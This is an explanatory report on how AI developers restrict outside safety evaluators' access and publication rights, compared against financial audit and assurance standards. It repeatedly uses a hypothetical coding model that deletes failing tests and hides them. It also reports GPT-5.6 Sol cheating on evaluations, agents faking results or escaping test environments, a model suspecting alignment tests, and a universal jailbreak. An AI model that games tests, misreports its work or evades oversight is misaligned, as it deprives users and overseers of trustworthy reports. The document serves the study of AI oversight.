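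METR's embedded team may also say publicly that it considers a redaction excessive, as long as it doesn't reveal the redacted contents. Suppose the company removes the rate at which the coding model deletes tests. An evaluator allowed only to disclose redactions could write that a figure is missing. METR could add that the figure would not help a competitor and that users need it, and the company would then have to defend its decision. Outsiders still could not judge who is right, because neither party could show them the passage.

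In July and August 2026, METR and Redwood attacked OpenAI's system for monitoring its agents. They wrote a 61-page report for the company and agreed to publish only a broad summary. OpenAI could redact sensitive information from the summary, and the evaluators could not independently disclose that it had done so, according to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. The evaluators said they expected greater transparency in future evaluations.

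### Attestation for what staff say

Apollo's agreement with OpenAI has a separate rule for conversations with employees. Under the terms that thezvi quotes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Apollo may publish information based on such conversations only if it can establish the finding independently or OpenAI provides a formal attestation, which is a statement that a fact is true that Apollo may then cite.

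Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that the in-house coding model has been deleting tests since July. If Apollo finds the deletions in records it is allowed to use, it can use those records to report them. If the records that show them are outside the agreed scope, Apollo has to ask the company to attest to what the engineer said. If the company agrees, readers get a statement that the company has checked and is accountable for, which is better evidence than an engineer's recollection. If the company declines, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions, but it cannot repeat what the engineer said.

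A company has good reason to want this rule, since an employee may misremember an event or know only part of it, and a casual remark could otherwise appear as a finding. However, the rule gives the company the most control over facts that only its staff know, which are the facts evaluators need interviews to learn. The request for an attestation could also show the company who had talked to Apollo, especially if only a few people knew about the problem.

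### The publication terms compared

The table is ordered roughly from tightest to loosest control. The order is partly a matter of judgement, since a contract can tightly restrict the report but freely allow disclosure of its limits.

| Agreement | The developer's control over the report | What the evaluator may tell readers about the limits |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's 2025 excerpts | Written approval before any publication | Nothing without consent, because the terms are confidential |
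| Anthropic's lowest tier, including SecureBio | Approval before publication | Not public |
| OpenAI with METR and Redwood, summer 2026 | Broad summary only, with redactions | No independent right to disclose redactions |
| OpenAI and Transluce | Redactions of non-public information; no results on internal-only models | Refused requests for access, and whether OpenAI's restrictions meaningfully affected the conclusions |
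| OpenAI and Apollo Research | Redactions of confidential information; attestation rule for staff conversations | The effect of redactions, declined attestations and questions it could not assess |
| Anthropic and METR, reports of 5 November | Redactions of any non-public information | That Anthropic made redactions, and whether findings depended on them |
| Anthropic's middle tier | Redactions, but no approval | May contest redactions publicly |
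| Anthropic and METR's embedded team | Redactions in narrow categories, but no veto | May contest redactions publicly |

Apollo Research will publish two reports, one on training incentives and one on evaluations, internal use and whether subversive reasoning would be detectable. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but may not ask it to remove a finding just because it is unfavourable. Apollo could therefore report that a model had tried to subvert its controls inside the company, even if OpenAI had the supporting transcript removed. Apollo can explain how the missing evidence affects its conclusions and how far readers can assess them independently. It calls such rights "meta-transparency" and considers them an essential part of the pilot.

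Transluce set out its terms in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. It has editorial control over its report but may not publish results on internal-only models, and it will have access to at least one. A redaction normally leaves a visible gap in the text. But if Transluce has to leave out an entire model, its report can still be complete and accurate about the released models, and readers may assume that the others behave the same way. In the invented case they would be wrong, because the in-house version deletes the tests.

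Transluce reduced this danger by announcing the restriction before it started work. It will also give its complete, unredacted findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. It can take disagreements with OpenAI about redactions or access to the company's executives and then to the committee. The committee could act on a problem in an in-house model even if the public never heard of it. Transluce describes the committee as independent, but the committee is part of OpenAI's governance, so it cannot replace readers who have no connection with the company.

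The ban on publishing internal-only results preserves much of the 2025 rule about unreleased models, although Transluce may now disclose the ban publicly. The 2025 definition would have stopped applying to a model once OpenAI released it. Transluce's announcement leaves unclear whether the new ban would also lapse if OpenAI released the in-house model before the report came out. Apollo's summary of its publication terms mentions no such ban, and one of its reports is supposed to cover the use of models inside the company.

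Apollo and Transluce both write that OpenAI may "request" redactions, but neither says what happens if OpenAI and the evaluator never agree. The word "request" suggests that an evaluator could refuse. However, Transluce warns that redactions could limit how much of the evidence it can share, and it has a procedure for appealing against them, which suggests that an evaluator could not simply ignore a request.

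### The September promises and the October negotiations

In September 2026 Amodei argued that AI companies should let outsiders publish their key findings "without editorial control", and within days OpenAI endorsed "editorial independence" for assessors. But two people familiar with the companies' private talks with evaluators said that Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict editorial control over what evaluators could publish as recently as 5 October, according to Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (13 October 2026). By 8 October, one person said, Anthropic's talks with some evaluators appeared to have evolved. Reuters reported no similar change at OpenAI.

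The companies worried that embedded evaluators might carry trade secrets to a competitor, according to Reuters. The two sides also discussed having employees observe the evaluators at work, and barring anyone embedded at one company from working at another at the same time.

Reuters had also seen a contract showing that AI companies' existing terms can bar evaluators from publishing confidential information without consent. On its own, this is weaker evidence than the sources' account, because technology companies routinely impose such terms on firms they work with, and OpenAI had published a similar one a year earlier. Such a ban gives the company control over the whole report only if "confidential information" includes the evaluator's own findings, as it does in OpenAI's excerpts. Reuters did not report how the contract it saw defined the term.

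Anthropic replied that "seeking significant control" did not accurately describe all of its discussions with evaluators. It said it had made clear in current talks with evaluators it had worked with before that they control their methods, criteria and conclusions and decide what to publish. But it confirmed that it reserves the right to comment on and approve new evaluators' reports while those evaluators learn how its models operate and establish a working relationship. Anthropic did not say in the reply what it was asking for on 5 October.

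OpenAI said that it was not seeking approval rights over the full text of reports. It told Reuters that its standard practice is to redact confidential information, and that evaluators can disclose whether it made major redactions. However, its 2025 contract language required written approval before any publication, and its agreement on METR's post about GPT-5.6 Sol in the summer of 2026 also gave it an approval right. METR and Redwood also had no independent right to disclose redactions after their exercise that summer. OpenAI may have been describing a practice that it had only recently adopted, as the terms it agreed with Apollo and Transluce in November match its description.

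Amodei's September promise covered key findings, so a company could remove some of the evidence without breaking it. Under OpenAI's statement that month, assessors would control their findings, but AI companies could protect sensitive information. A right to approve the entire report, which Reuters' sources appear to describe, would conflict with both statements. If the sources are right, both companies were negotiating in early October for terms that contradicted what they had said publicly a few weeks before.

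By mid-November the companies had come much closer to keeping their promises, at least for some evaluators. METR's embedded team does not need Anthropic's approval to publish, and Reuters quotes the team's commitment to describe the scope, access and other limitations of its work. SecureBio still needs approval, even though it had reviewed an earlier Anthropic report. Faculty's position is less clear. When Anthropic named it as the first embedded evaluator in September, how it would report its findings was still undecided. If Anthropic treats Faculty as a new evaluator, it could reserve the right to approve Faculty's reports too.

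## Why do developers want these limits, and what do evaluators ask for instead?

Most of the reasons AI developers give for limiting external audits would apply even to a company with nothing to hide. The fear of leaks to competitors dominated the negotiations of October 2026. Evaluators still know what they learned even if a contract forbids them to share it. A method that halves the cost of training may fit into one sentence, and someone who later helps to examine a rival's training runs might use it without meaning to. The field is also small. METR's *Featured Research* page lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon as companies with which METR has piloted risk assessments, so one non-profit may hold confidential material from five competitors.

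The theft of a model's weights would do more lasting damage. Anyone with a copy can run the model on other computers, train away its safeguards and keep it for good. An evaluator who holds the weights, or a password to the system that stores them, gives thieves a second place to attack. In August 2026, METR disclosed two security incidents. Attackers had stolen a key that lets software query public AI models, and later systematically probed METR's publicly accessible systems. METR believes they reached nothing sensitive either time. In February, METR (2026) had described its defences, which include automatic alerts, advice from outside security experts and tests at least once a year. The incidents show that evaluators attract attackers, but are weak evidence that evaluators are careless.

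Some findings are dangerous to publish. When the UK AI Security Institute tested GPT-5.5, it found a "universal jailbreak", a single attack pattern that got past the model's safeguards on the malicious cyber requests OpenAI had supplied. Anyone who read the details before OpenAI fixed the flaw could have used the jailbreak. A report on biological weapons could do similar harm by explaining which step of a procedure the model gets right.

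Customers expect a company not to show their conversations to strangers, and some have contracts that forbid it. If a company shows an outsider a lawyer's memo, a court may decide that the company has given up its legal privilege, and opponents in a lawsuit could then demand the memo. Companies that face lawsuits and an investigation by the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, run this risk.

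### The case for a defined question

Developers also argue that a short examination cannot finish without a defined question. In September 2026 OpenAI proposed that AI companies and assessors agree on scope and access before testing, Reuters reported. Assessors would also disclose their methods and conflicts of interest. An evaluator with six weeks cannot study everything a company does, and the employees who collect records and answer questions have other work. The Frontier Model Forum points out that re-running a full set of tests takes a lot of time and computing power, and that few outside organisations can do it well. It suggests that a limited check may be enough for models far from any dangerous threshold.

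OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (May 2026) adds the technical argument that a model's score depends on its "harness", the software that gives the model tools, keeps track of its work and lets it retry failed steps. The score also depends on how many tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes) the test allows. When the UK AI Security Institute raised that limit from 10 million to 100 million in a cyber-security test, performance improved by up to 59% and was still rising. Cheating distorts scores too, as it did for GPT-5.6 Sol. METR's estimate for GPT-5.4 fell from about 13 hours to about 6 when METR excluded successes achieved by cheating.

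Unless evaluators state the claim they are testing, readers cannot tell whether a score shows the most a model can do, how it compares with another model, or how well its safeguards resist attack. For the hypothetical coding model that deletes failing tests, "Does it hide its mistakes?" could mean how often it hides them in ordinary work or whether a hostile tester can make it hide them. An evaluator would need records of real jobs to answer the first question and a set of deliberate provocations to answer the second.

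This is a good argument for stating the question, but not for having the developer choose it. OpenAI also says in a footnote that the playbook does not settle how outsiders should evaluate misalignment, or a model's tendency to do something as opposed to its ability. Apollo and METR are examining misalignment at OpenAI.

Evaluators can also use a wide range of evidence to answer a narrow question. An evaluator could agree to study only the deleted tests and still search every log, message and training record that might explain them. Developers already accept that evaluators should choose their own methods, at least for some work. The Frontier Model Forum describes "robustness" assessments in which outsiders do this, and in November 2025 OpenAI described its independent testing as open-ended in the same sense, though each test concerned a particular capability.

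### The evaluators' conditions

In September 2026 evaluators published an open letter with their own minimum conditions. More than 200 researchers have signed it, among them Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks on which current AI models depend. METR published a proposal on 14 October, the day before Anthropic announced METR's terms, and Apollo has set out a standard for embedded evaluation. Their conditions, and the practice of some evaluators on funding, cover six subjects:

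- **Access.** The letter asks for broad access to AI companies. METR's standard of employee-like access includes training code and the company's simulation tools, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). Apollo also asks for the access of an employee.
- **Interviews.** METR asks developers to allow private interviews with staff.
- **Publication.** The letter asks for independent control of findings. METR wants timely publication and openness about redactions and limits on access.
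- **Funding.** METR takes no payment for risk assessments, but evaluators and developers have no common rule.
- **Commercial ties.** The letter says embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess.
- **Retaliation.** The letter asks for protection from it.

The two sides are closer on publication than on access. METR expects some redactions and asks for openness about them, and OpenAI's September position already gave assessors control of their findings. On access, they disagree about who decides what is relevant. OpenAI wants the parties to settle access before testing, while Apollo and METR want enough access to find out what they need to see as they work.

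Apollo Research (2026) gave part of its reason in May, arguing that AI agents' behaviour is harder to predict and verify because they choose their own strategies and may act differently when they repeat the same task.

METR asks for still more after a serious incident. According to The Decoder, it proposed in July that independent researchers lead or review the investigation, run the models involved and analyse their training data. By then, METR had documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers acted against users' intentions, broke out of test environments or faked results. Logs record what an agent did, but investigators often have to run the model again to learn why. With the invented coding model, they could repeat a long job without the deadline and see whether the model still deleted the test. They might also find in the training data that earlier versions had earned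 higher scores by deleting tests.

The requests for private interviews and for protection from retaliation depend on each other. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, two of the three safety researchers OpenAI dismissed, believe they lost their jobs because of how they communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputes this. Balesni also wrote that former colleagues were afraid to speak and worried that someone would search their personal phones for messages to evaluators. His account is secondhand, but if employees do have that fear, an interview the company knows about will not reassure them.

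A company can also retaliate against evaluators by not inviting them back. Rumman Chowdhury, who runs the evaluation organisation Humane Intelligence, told Reuters that evaluators have "very privileged access" but know "that it comes at a cost". Evaluators would need a right to return, or a third party who decides which evaluators a company must admit, because a promise not to sue them would not remove this pressure.

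### Who chooses and pays the evaluator?

Faculty, the Accenture business that Anthropic chose as its first embedded evaluator, would probably fail the letter's test on commercial ties. According to *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* in Tom's Guide, Accenture and Anthropic already ran a joint business group under a partnership announced in December 2025. Anthropic will pay Accenture directly for its work, and each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in AI safety over five years.

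Accenture therefore has reason to avoid offending Anthropic, since a harsh report could endanger both its evaluation fee and their joint business, which depends on customers trusting Anthropic's models. Faculty may not be lenient, though, because Accenture has many other clients, and a reputation for hiding problems could cost it more than this contract is worth. Faculty's chief executive, Marc Warner, told Reuters that evaluators are useful only if people can trust what they report. But outsiders cannot see which considerations matter more when someone at Faculty decides whether to call a failure "serious" or "occasional".

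*A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) describes several ways an evaluator can lose its independence. The evaluator may depend on repeat contracts from one developer. Its staff may own shares in a company they used to work for, or hope to work for a company they are now examining. The paper cites Arthur Andersen as a warning. Andersen audited the energy company Enron while earning millions from it in consulting fees, and ignored signs of fraud. Like Andersen, Accenture combines an examination with other business for the same client, which the letter would forbid.

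Evaluators that refuse developers' fees still need developers to give them access. METR can turn down their money because it raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), which promotes and carries out audits of AI companies, refuses cash from the leading developers and their executives, according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026). Few organisations can raise enough from donors to do the same. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, told CNBC that the field needs "a viable business model".

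Koivula and Tlaie take the German inspection associations known as TÜV as a model. After a boiler explosion at a brewery in 1865, more than 20 entrepreneurs founded an association to inspect and insure steam boilers. AI developers could similarly pay into a common fund whose managers could assign the evaluators. The companies would still pay for the evaluations, but none could punish a critical evaluator by hiring a more agreeable one. Anthropic is also discussing pilots with non-profits that would use their own money. These evaluators wouldn't depend on Anthropic for a fee, but Anthropic would still choose them.

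### Which reasons justify which limits?

Developers' reasons often justify keeping information out of a published report, but they less often justify withholding it from an evaluator who has signed a confidentiality agreement. The table shows how each reason applies to both cases.

| Reason | Does it justify withholding from the public? | Does it justify withholding from the evaluator? |
|---|---|---|
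| Trade secrets | Yes, for technical details, but not for the conclusion | Only if the detail has no bearing on the question |
| Theft of weights | Yes | It justifies refusing a copy of the weights, but not refusing use of the model |
| Dangerous biological or cyber findings | Yes, for usable details | Rarely, if the evaluator has the right expertise and security |
| Customer privacy | Yes, for anything that identifies a customer | Often for raw conversations, but not for anonymised records or statistics |
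| Legal privilege | Yes, for legal advice | Yes for the advice, but not for the underlying facts |
| Need for a defined question | No | It can justify a narrower scope, but not missing evidence within it |
| Embarrassment or loss of sales | No | No |

Trade secrets are the hardest case because the information a competitor wants may also reveal a risk. A source familiar with past dealings told Reuters that this overlap leads to disputes and redactions. Reasoning traces are an example. In a test described in OpenAI's playbook, Apollo gave GPT-5.5 a motive to do badly on purpose by letting it understand that high scores might block its release. The model still answered correctly, but in 52% of those samples its reasoning traces showed moderate or stronger signs that it suspected an alignment test, against none in the comparison cases. OpenAI could reasonably keep the full traces from the public,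 but without them Apollo would have reported the good behaviour and missed a reason to doubt it.

Dangerous findings are an even weaker reason to limit access, because evaluators often produce them. The UK AI Security Institute, for example, already knew how its own jailbreak worked. The Frontier Model Forum says that outside experts may be especially useful in classified or highly specialised areas, where the developer may lack the necessary data or expertise. Dangerous findings in those areas may be safer with the evaluator than with the developer.

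A company can usually meet its duties to customers and protect legal privilege without denying evaluators all access. It can remove names from conversations, or run the evaluator's search itself and share the counts, though the evaluator then needs some way to check that the search was complete. It can also withhold a lawyer's memo about an incident and still share the command log, because a fact, such as a model deleting a test on a certain day, does not become privileged when a lawyer writes it down.

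Security concerns can justify background checks on each evaluator, but not choosing evaluators for their opinions. They can also justify an end date for access, since every open account is a risk, but not a visit too short for evaluators to answer their question. Cost is a better reason for a short visit. Protecting trade secrets might justify telling an engineer not to discuss a particular technique, but it is hard to see how it could justify giving the company advance notice of every conversation.

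If a company can remove specific secrets from a report, none of these reasons supports a right to approve the whole report. METR noted that the OpenAI team that had to approve the post on GPT-5.6 Sol handled communications as well as legal matters. Lawyers and engineers can identify secrets without the help of a communications department, whose job is to look after the company's image. Other arrangements show that approval rights are not essential. *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) states that METR's pilot agreements gave the participating companies no right to approve that industry-wide publication. When METR evaluated Claude Opus 5.5 without pay in September, Anthropic could review and edit the summary, but METR approved the final text.

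Companies have the weakest case for secrecy when they want to hide that a limit exists. A thief or competitor learns nothing useful from a sentence such as "We did not see customer data." Occasionally, just mentioning a project could reveal a secret, but the company can then ask for vaguer wording.

### Ways to reduce the risk of access

The most developed attempt to match limits to actual dangers is *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), from the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence and security think tank. It drew on 39 experts, including people from AI developers and evaluators, and on three workshops held in late 2025. Google supported the project, although the paper says its views are not necessarily Google's.

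Their "access-risk matrix" is a grid. One side lists six types of access, which range from sending the model queries to seeing its internals, its training and evaluation data, and the computers it runs on. The other side lists seven risks:

- theft of the model
- reconstruction of its capabilities, for instance by training another model on its answers
- manipulation of the model
- ways around its safeguards
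- accidental exposure of information
- stolen credentials
- access that persists after it should have ended

The matrix gives each combination an indicative severity. The paper proposes technical, procedural or contractual controls for each risk and assigns responsibility for them to the developer, the evaluator or both. For example, an evaluator who can only send queries cannot steal the weights but may well find a way around the safeguards. The developer could let such an evaluator test freely and require secure handling of any successful attack. If the main worry is stolen credentials, as in METR's first incident, short-lived passwords would help more than a ban on reading training records.

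This method requires a developer that refuses access to name the danger, which is harder than citing "security". The paper says that its list of risks and controls is incomplete and will have to change. The severity ratings also cover only the risks of granting access. To decide well, a company would have to weigh each rating against what the evaluator would fail to find without that access.

Several compromises are in use or under discussion. METR's team at Anthropic works on company hardware, which a company can set up so that files cannot leave it. But the company can probably also see which files the evaluators open, and may guess what they suspect before they are ready to ask about it. The contract could restrict who reads the access records and for what purpose, so that a security team can look for theft without telling the managers under examination which files the evaluators opened.

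The escorts that companies and evaluators discussed in October may deter evaluators from copying model weights, but employees are unlikely to criticise their managers in front of an escort. Evaluators could be escorted for other work but interview employees alone, since a conversation doesn't put the weights at risk.

The proposed ban on working inside two developers at once would directly address the fear of leaks to rivals. If it applied to whole organisations, each contract would make a large share of the small field unavailable to other developers, and no one could compare practices across companies. Applying it to individuals instead, with a waiting period before they work inside another developer, would cause much less disruption.

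Staged access, as in Anthropic's three tiers, lets a developer test an evaluator's discretion on less sensitive material first. Brundage and colleagues propose four "AI Assurance Levels" that run from a time-limited audit of a system to continuous verification designed to withstand deception. These levels indicate how much confidence an audit can support, while Anthropic's tiers depend more on its relationship with the evaluator. A developer could use both, but it should publish the conditions for moving up a tier. Otherwise, an evaluator may suspect that it has to write a mild first report to get more access.

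### Tests that evaluators keep secret

Evaluators also have secrets to protect. If a developer sees the test questions, they may end up in the training data of its next model, on purpose or by accident, and that model could then pass because it had learned the answers. OpenAI's playbook calls this contamination and recommends private or newly written tasks. In the invented case, a company that knew which failing tests the evaluator had planted could train the model to leave those alone, but the model might still delete others.

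It is difficult to keep test questions private from the developer when the model runs on the developer's computers. The Future of Life Institute (2025) cites a commitment that developers will not store or analyse the inputs and outputs of outside test runs without the evaluators' express permission. It also cites Anthropic's statement that external evaluations use settings under which the company retains no data. But developers have a legitimate use for these records, which can reveal that someone is stealing a model's capabilities or misusing an unreleased version. Deleting the records protects the test but somewhat weakens security, and evaluators generally have to trust that the developer has deleted them.

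AVERI and Google tried a technical solution in a "double-blind" audit, which hid AVERI's questions from Google and the model's weights from AVERI. They used a secure enclave, a protected part of a computer that runs agreed software and releases only agreed results. According to MINT Research, Carly Tryens described this on AVERI's site as a middle ground between "share everything" and "share nothing".

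An enclave suits an evaluation with fixed questions and a score. It could run the hypothetical coding model on a thousand secret jobs and report how many tests the model deleted, without exposing the jobs or the weights. It would be much less useful to an evaluator who wants to read one strange log, ask an engineer about it and then decide what to look at next. The developer would still have to give that evaluator direct access to logs and staff.

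## Would established audit standards accept such limits?

Before a financial audit starts, the auditor and the client agree in writing on what it will cover. An audit of a company's accounts, for example, isn't expected to cover fire safety in its factories. But audit standards are strict about limits that withhold evidence the auditor needs to answer the agreed question. By that test, some terms in AI developers' contracts are ordinary, while others would prevent an accountant from calling the work an audit.

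The International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB) writes the international standards, and Ireland, Australia, Malaysia and other countries issue their own editions. Accountants have had to decide in detail what to do when a company they are examining refuses to hand something over, so the rules below are a useful comparison even though the IAASB did not write them for AI models.

### Limits that a client proposes before the audit

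IAASA's *International Standard on Auditing (Ireland) 210* (2026), the Irish regulator's edition of ISA 210, requires an auditor of accounts to check certain preconditions before accepting the work. The regulator revised it in May for financial periods that begin on or after 15 December 2026. The company must use acceptable accounting rules, because otherwise the auditor has nothing to measure the accounts against. Its managers must also agree to provide all the relevant information they know of, any further information the auditor asks for, and "unrestricted access to persons within the entity" from whom the auditor decides evidence is needed. The UK's Financial Reporting Council (FRC) uses the same wording about access in its own edition.

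If the managers will not agree, the auditor must turn the work down unless a law requires the audit. ISA 210 also bars an auditor from accepting the work as an audit if the auditor believes a restriction in the proposed contract will leave too little evidence for any opinion on the accounts, again unless a law requires it. In its guidance *Agreeing the terms of audit engagements*, ICAEW, an accountants' institute for England and Wales, tells auditors to decline such an appointment.

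The rule on contract restrictions covers only severe cases. A restriction that affected one small part of the accounts would not trigger it, because the auditor could still give an opinion on the rest. The rule also does not stop an accountant from doing the limited work, provided that nobody presents it as an audit.

Suppose the company with the invented coding model wanted an audit of the statement "Our models report failed tests honestly", but its contract withheld every command log. Only the logs show whether the model deleted a test, so an auditor could tell before signing that they would be unable to reach a conclusion. An auditor who applied ISA 210 to this case would have to refuse the engagement.

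Once the two sides agree, they record the terms in an engagement letter. The letter sets out the audit's objective and scope, each side's responsibilities, and the expected form of the report. It must also state that the report may differ from that form, so the client signs a contract that allows for an unwelcome opinion.

If a client asks to change the terms during an audit, the auditor may agree only if there is a reasonable justification. A misunderstanding about what an audit involves may be one. IAASA gives the example of an unjustified request in which the auditor cannot get enough evidence about the money customers owe, and the company asks for a less thorough review instead to avoid a bad opinion. If the auditor refuses the change and the managers will not let the original audit continue, the auditor must withdraw where the law allows it and work out whether to inform the owners or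 a regulator.

### Limits that appear during the audit

A company may also accept the auditor's terms and refuse access later. For example, managers might stop the auditor from watching staff count the stock, or from asking outsiders to confirm an account balance. Both examples come from *International Standard on Auditing 705 (Revised)*, in the version effective for periods ending on or after 15 December 2016.

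If such a limit is likely to affect the opinion, the auditor first asks the managers to remove it. If they refuse, the auditor tells the people who govern the company, usually its board, and looks for another way to get the evidence. An auditor who missed the stock count might be able to count the goods a week later and use the sales records to work out the earlier stock. If the substitute is good enough, the missing procedure does not count as a scope limitation under ISA 705.

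If no substitute is good enough, the auditor has to judge how much the missing evidence could matter. An error is "material" if it is large enough to influence people who rely on the accounts. It is "pervasive" if it spreads beyond particular items, affects a substantial proportion of the accounts, or concerns a disclosure that readers need in order to understand them. The auditor's report can then take one of four forms:

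- **Unmodified opinion.** The accounts are free of material error. People often call this a clean opinion.
- **Qualified opinion.** The accounts are sound except for a matter that the auditor describes. The auditor has either found a material error or lacks evidence about something that could be material, but the problem is not pervasive.
- **Adverse opinion.** The auditor has enough evidence and concludes that the accounts contain errors that are both material and pervasive.
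- **Disclaimer of opinion.** The auditor gives no opinion, because the missing evidence could conceal errors that are both material and pervasive.

If managers caused a gap in the audit evidence and its possible effects are pervasive, the auditor should withdraw where that is practicable and lawful, and otherwise disclaim an opinion. An auditor who has nearly finished may instead complete as much of the audit as possible, disclaim an opinion, explain the limit in the report and then withdraw.

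If the company behind the coding model withheld the logs of one little-used version, a qualified opinion on its honesty statement might be enough. If it withheld the logs of every long job, the evaluator would know nothing about the jobs on which the model deletes tests, and a disclaimer or withdrawal would be more appropriate. If it released all the logs and they showed the deletions, there would be no scope limitation to report, but the evaluator would have to choose between a qualified and an adverse opinion because the statement would be wrong.

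ISA 705 also restricts the wording of a modified opinion. An auditor who lacks evidence has to write "except for the possible effects of" the matter. The standard rules out "subject to" as not clear or forceful enough. The report must also explain why the evidence is missing. An auditor who disclaims an opinion on the accounts as a whole may not give a clean opinion on one part of them in the same report, because the two would contradict each other. AI evaluators have no such rules, so one could write that a model "showed no sign of deception" and mention several pages later that the company had withheld the logs of all long jobs.

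### Assurance on subjects other than accounts

Auditing a model's honesty is very different from auditing a balance sheet. A closer comparison is the IAASB's *International Standard on Assurance Engagements 3000 (Revised)* (2013), which covers assurance on everything except past financial information. The details here follow a later edition, the Malaysian Institute of Accountants' *International Standard on Assurance Engagements 3000 (Revised)* (2022).

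Under ISAE 3000, a practitioner (the person or firm doing the work) gathers evidence about a subject, compares it with stated criteria and gives a conclusion meant to increase other people's confidence. To give "reasonable assurance", the practitioner does enough work to make the risk of a wrong conclusion acceptably low and states the conclusion positively, for example that the model reports failed tests accurately. "Limited assurance" requires less work, and the practitioner reports only whether they found anything that suggests the claim is wrong. They must also warn readers in the report that the assurance is substantially lower.

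Many findings about AI models could sound like firm conclusions when the evidence supports only limited ones. For example, "We found no sign that the model hides its mistakes" is a limited conclusion at best, but a hurried reader may remember it as "the model does not hide its mistakes".

A practitioner must refuse an engagement that has no suitable criteria. Suitable criteria are complete, reliable, neutral, understandable and relevant to the people who will use the report. Complete criteria leave out nothing that could reasonably be expected to change a reader's decision, and reliable criteria lead different practitioners to reasonably consistent results. Vague expectations do not qualify, so "the model is honest" would fail. A criterion such as "the model's closing message mentions every test that failed or that the model removed" might pass, because two people could read the same log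 and reach the same answer.

A precise criterion can still be unsuitable, such as the number of mistakes the model admits when users ask. ISAE 3000 allows criteria written for a single engagement, as long as they do not produce a misleading report. The engagement is also more likely to have what the standard calls a rational purpose if the report's intended readers helped choose the criteria. A developer may therefore propose the criteria, but the practitioner has to check that they would not mislead those readers.

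Practitioners may also examine only part of a subject. The standard gives the example of a company that asks for assurance on a few of its programmes with good environmental results, and suggests that the practitioner consider whether the company is leaving out more significant programmes with less favourable results. Similarly, a practitioner hired to examine the invented company's public coding model would have good reason to ask whether the company used other versions in-house, even if the contract did not cover them.

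The rules on limits largely follow those for audits of financial accounts. A practitioner must not accept a contract as an assurance engagement if its restrictions would make a conclusion impossible. A practitioner who later finds that evidence is missing must qualify the conclusion, disclaim one or withdraw. The practitioner is not allowed to switch from reasonable to limited assurance because evidence is lacking.

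ISAE 3000, however, is more flexible than ISA 210 about interviews. The practitioner must expect to get the necessary evidence. Under the guidance, asking the company to agree to unrestricted access to its staff may help establish this, but the standard does not make that agreement a precondition. A company could restrict interviews without automatically disqualifying the engagement, if the practitioner could get the same evidence from documents and logs.

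People who are not accountants can also use ISAE 3000. They must follow rules on ethics, independence and quality control at least as demanding as those for accountants, and identify those rules in their report. METR or Apollo could in principle do this. Either could then describe its work as assurance under a recognised standard, but would have to refuse some contracts.

### When the client agrees the tests

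In an "agreed-upon procedures" engagement, the client is supposed to help decide what the practitioner does. The IAASB's *International Standard on Related Services 4400 (Revised)* (2020) governs engagements of this kind whose terms were agreed since January 2022. The practitioner carries out the tests that both sides have agreed and reports the factual results without giving an opinion, so readers draw their own conclusions.

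Agreed-upon procedures engagements can cover subjects far from accounting. The IAASB's examples include watching the destruction of fake goods and checking how a lottery generates its draws. Its *International Standard on Related Services (ISRS) 4400 (Revised)* page attributes the revision to growing demand for these engagements, particularly from funders who want to know how recipients spent their grants. A funder may not need an accountant's view of the whole organisation if it only wants to know whether each invoice matches a payment.

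A similar job for an AI evaluator would be to run a thousand specified coding tasks, compare each closing message with the command log and count the mismatches. The evaluator might find that the model failed to mention a deleted test in 14 of the thousand. Another evaluator who followed the same steps should get an equivalent result, which ISRS 4400 expects of any finding. If the model's answers vary from run to run, the two evaluators might have to agree in advance on how much variation to accept. The evaluator could not add that the model was "generally honest", because that would be a conclusion.

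The report must make these limits plain by stating that the practitioner takes no position on whether the tests were appropriate, that the work is not assurance, and that further tests might have revealed other matters. The standard also advises care with words such as "audit", "assurance" and "we certify", which may mislead readers. The international ethics code for accountants does not require the practitioner to be independent of the client for this kind of work, though a law or contract may. The report must say whether the practitioner was required to be independent.

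Even here the client cannot choose any tests it likes. The practitioner has to understand the purpose of the work and must refuse it if the tests are clearly unsuitable for that purpose. One warning sign in ISRS 4400 is a choice of tests meant to bias readers' decisions. Suppose the invented company knew that its model deleted tests only on long jobs, and asked for a thousand short ones to reassure customers. A practitioner who knew this would have to decline, even though every number in the report would be correct.

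ISAE 3000 and ISRS 4400 are both current, but IAASB (2026) has published narrow amendments to them that apply from mid-December 2026. The amendments cover how practitioners use the work of outside experts, so they could matter to an accounting firm that hires AI specialists to read a model's logs.

### Apollo's terms under these standards

Apollo Research's pilot at OpenAI is a good test case because both sides have published many of its terms. The table classifies each published term by its closest equivalent in the standards. Apollo has not offered to follow these standards, so the table is only a comparison.

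| Term | Closest equivalent | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Four agreed claims about subversion | Ordinary scoping | A practitioner may examine part of a larger subject |
| Agreed models and periods only | Ordinary scoping if the conclusion has the same limits, otherwise a scope limitation | Evidence about some models cannot support a claim about all of them |
| Six staff for four months | Ordinary scoping | Becomes a problem only if they cannot gather enough evidence in that time |
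| OpenAI may withhold relevant information on technical, security or intellectual property grounds | Scope limitation if no other evidence will do | The missing information falls within the agreed question |
| OpenAI decides which employees Apollo may interview | Scope limitation if Apollo needs others; not acceptable in a financial audit | ISA 210 leaves this choice to the auditor |
| Apollo needs independent evidence or an attestation to publish what staff say | Limit on reporting | Apollo has the information but may be unable to use it in public |
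| OpenAI may request redaction of confidential evidence | Usually acceptable | Assurance reports give a conclusion and a summary of the work, not all the evidence |
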